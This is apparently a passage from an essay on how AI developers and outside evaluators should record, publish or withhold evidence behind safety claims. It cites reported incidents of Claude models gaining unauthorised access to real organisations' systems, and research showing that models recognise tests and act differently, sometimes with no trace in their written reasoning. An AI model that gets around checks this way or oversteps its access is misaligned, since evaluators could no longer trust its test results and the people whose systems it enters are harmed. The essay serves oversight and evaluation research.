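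Analysis can introduce the same kind of error. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and from the assumptions about task difficulty that lowered the bottom of METR's range to 1.1.

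Sometimes the description of the test is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anyone who copied the conditions from the test plan would have wrongly recorded that the models had no internet access, so somebody has to check the conditions against the logs.

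### Models that recognise tests

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic tried to measure how often this happens with Mythos 5.2. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

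Looking inside the model was the right approach. Another LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes how researchers found an earlier Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no sign of either in its written reasoning. Counting remarks like "this looks like a test" would have missed those cases.

But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't provide one. Suppose an audit finds serious misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. If awareness made no difference, the rate outside tests is also 1%. If all the misbehaviour came from the 57% of transcripts that awareness didn't affect, and the other 43% would have had the same rate without it, the rate outside tests is about 1.8%. If awareness was all that prevented misbehaviour in every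 one of the other 43%, the rate is 44%. Nobody believes the last figure, but the 43% doesn't rule it out. The rate outside tests could even be below 1%. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, notes that models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if they conclude that nothing real is at stake.

That study also suggests how to measure the effect. The researchers found the internal activity that goes with test awareness in several open-weight models, pushed the models toward or away from it, and compared their behaviour. Anthropic has used a similar technique on Claude Mythos Preview, whose April card has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

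Telling a model that it is being tested is an easier way to get a rough idea of whether that knowledge changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (53% instead of 57%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task, chosen because the line seemed likely to matter there. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one. Still, if the effect is real, a developer could run the labelled version 10,000 times and get a very precise estimate of 7%, when the rate that matters to its customers is nearer 34%.

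Developers could publish the rate from the ordinary test alongside the rate when the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed, and let experts judge which is closer to real use. Suppressing awareness may disturb other parts of the model, so the second rate may not match real use either, but the gap between the two would show how much awareness could affect the result. Where there is no number, a reviewer can at least flag the weakly supported claim. In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned aims as "Uncertain", because artificial traps are less informative about a model that can recognise them.

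### How nuclear and food safety panels keep records

Analysts of reactor accidents have had written rules for this kind of record since 2000, when the European Commission published a procedures guide by Cooke and Goossens. The guide grew out of a joint European and American study of how far radioactive material would spread after an accident and what harm it would do. It divides an elicitation into 15 steps, and most of the paperwork comes before any expert answers a question. The analysts write down what they want to know, which questions they will ask the experts and which seed questions they will use to score them, then test everything in a dry run. Afterwards they document how they combined the answers and how much the result changes if they leave out one expert or one seed question. In the example above, that check would have shown the influence of the expert who said 4%.

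The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert elicitation splits the documentation into layers. People who only need the answer get a short report of the results. Reviewers get a technical document that records the wording of the questions, how the organisers chose the experts, the evidence the experts received, and the details of the procedure.

Both traditions list the experts' names and employers but publish the answers under codes, so readers can't see who gave which answer. In Cooke's practice, the analysts keep the key so that a competent reviewer can check that the answers are genuine. Readers can still look for conflicts of interest in the list, and a junior scientist can contradict a famous one without facing consequences later.

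An AI developer using this system should have an outside body hold the key, because management could otherwise use it to find out which employee said 4%. Each code should also show whether the expert is an insider or an outsider, because readers may trust the two groups differently. More detail could identify an expert on a small panel, where "outside virologist" may describe only one person.

### The case for publishing the evidence

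Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants developers and outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to audit and the science is too young. In her view, readers still lack the evidence they need to form a view. They would still have to trust an investigator like METR not to lie, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

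She expects this to help in three ways. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that omit the practical details. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell whether an investigator who publishes only a verdict was careless or too friendly.

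The argument about evaluators seems the strongest of the three, because METR's reviews have helped readers most where METR gave its reasons, as it did for its findings on the staff survey.

Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on a security incident at Hugging Face had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. She still thinks a careful reader would interpret the report about as well as she does.

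### The case for withholding it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding evidence: some of it would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason clearly justifies withholding a working attack or a laboratory protocol. The second can serve more than Anthropic's own interests when the evidence concerns how to speed up AI research, since publishing it could make every developer faster. But withholding that evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to the redaction.

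Liability is a further deterrent. If the hospital's records leak, its lawyers could use the 4% estimate from one of the developer's six experts against the developer. A cautious company might therefore never ask for numbers. PulseAugur's summary of a METR note on disclosure mentions a similar danger, that developers may avoid discovering risks they would have to reveal. The best remedy is probably to require every developer to elicit estimates in the same way, so that no company gains by not asking.

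These objections apply mainly to the test conditions and results, which contain most of the hazardous details and trade secrets. The pooling formula, the six estimates and the number of attempts would not help a terrorist or a competitor, so a developer that withholds them needs a different justification.

### Redactions, annexes and outside reviewers

A developer that removes evidence can still describe how the removal affects the argument. A useful statement would be: "We have removed two test results that support claim 3. Without them, our estimate would be 0.5% instead of 1%." The reader then knows which claim the missing evidence supports and whether that evidence raises or lowers the estimate.

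According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August report described the acceleration of the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. The public wording was consistent with the company's best guess, but it would have left readers much surer than the company was that the factor was below 2.

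A report can leave out evidence without showing readers that anything is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in the February report, yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Another option is a confidential annex for regulators, who can see everything and act on it. This suits hazardous material well, but it doesn't help the hospital or the insurer, and it works only if the regulator has staff who can understand the annex. If the annex used the same numbered claims as the public report, officials could spot where the two differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress ask to see METR's full November assessment, by subpoena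 if necessary.

Outside reviewers can see the evidence on everyone else's behalf, but what their published words are worth depends on the terms. METR's have varied:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|
| May report on four developers | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control |
| October review of misalignment risk | Veto or redact the review (Anthropic did neither) |
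| November assessment of AI research | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had |
| November summary on Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit METR's draft, which METR then signed off |

The May terms come from METR's thread, as reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, and the Mythos 5.2 terms come from a note on independence by METR (2026). If the company can veto a review, readers can't tell whether it was suppressed or never happened, and if the company can edit one, they can't tell whether a criticism is missing because METR had none. The November assessment's terms are better, because METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed, and it added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

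Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so he may be inferring too much from the redactions. METR could have reduced the guesswork by giving two estimates, one from all the evidence and one from the public part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

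Outside evaluators' access to evidence has improved faster than its publication. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight. That doubt is reasonable because Anthropic chooses the evaluators, which gives those who hope to be invited back next year some reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data in the assessment published in November.

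### Keeping the old versions

A conclusion can be fully traceable to its evidence and still rest on a false premise. On 7 April 2026, in its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient to keep the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, the company disclosed that the filters included in those safeguards had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that hired them had no screening capable of stopping even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

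A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the log would have been empty whether or not anyone had tried anything. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and scan them with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model, and 62 came from neither.

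Someone who relied on the April verdict needs to know whether the risk was higher than Anthropic thought, or whether Anthropic would have reached the same verdict had it known the filters were off. They also need to know whether the verdict covers the months without filters or only the period after the repair. A revision record should include these answers and list every document that relies on the same mistaken premise, which may include the February 2026 risk report, since Anthropic published it while the gap was still open.

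It should also describe how the company searched for the mistake, because the search may be faulty too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. While assembling material for METR, it came across transcripts the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found the same four and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four known ones 5% of the time. The people who designed this scan also already knew what those four looked like.

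Keeping the superseded text takes little effort. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview opens with a list of corrections made a day after publication, one of which removed a quotation that came from a different model. METR went further with its reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and the February section on automated research. It published two versions of each, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic revised its text.

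A document published later can rest on earlier evidence. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, four days after its long assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but it records observations from 23 September, made with much less information. The long assessment covers the same snapshot of the model under the name "Model 3 Early". METR explains all this at the top of the summary. Without that explanation, a reader would have taken the older view for the newer one, and might not have realised that both concerned the same model.
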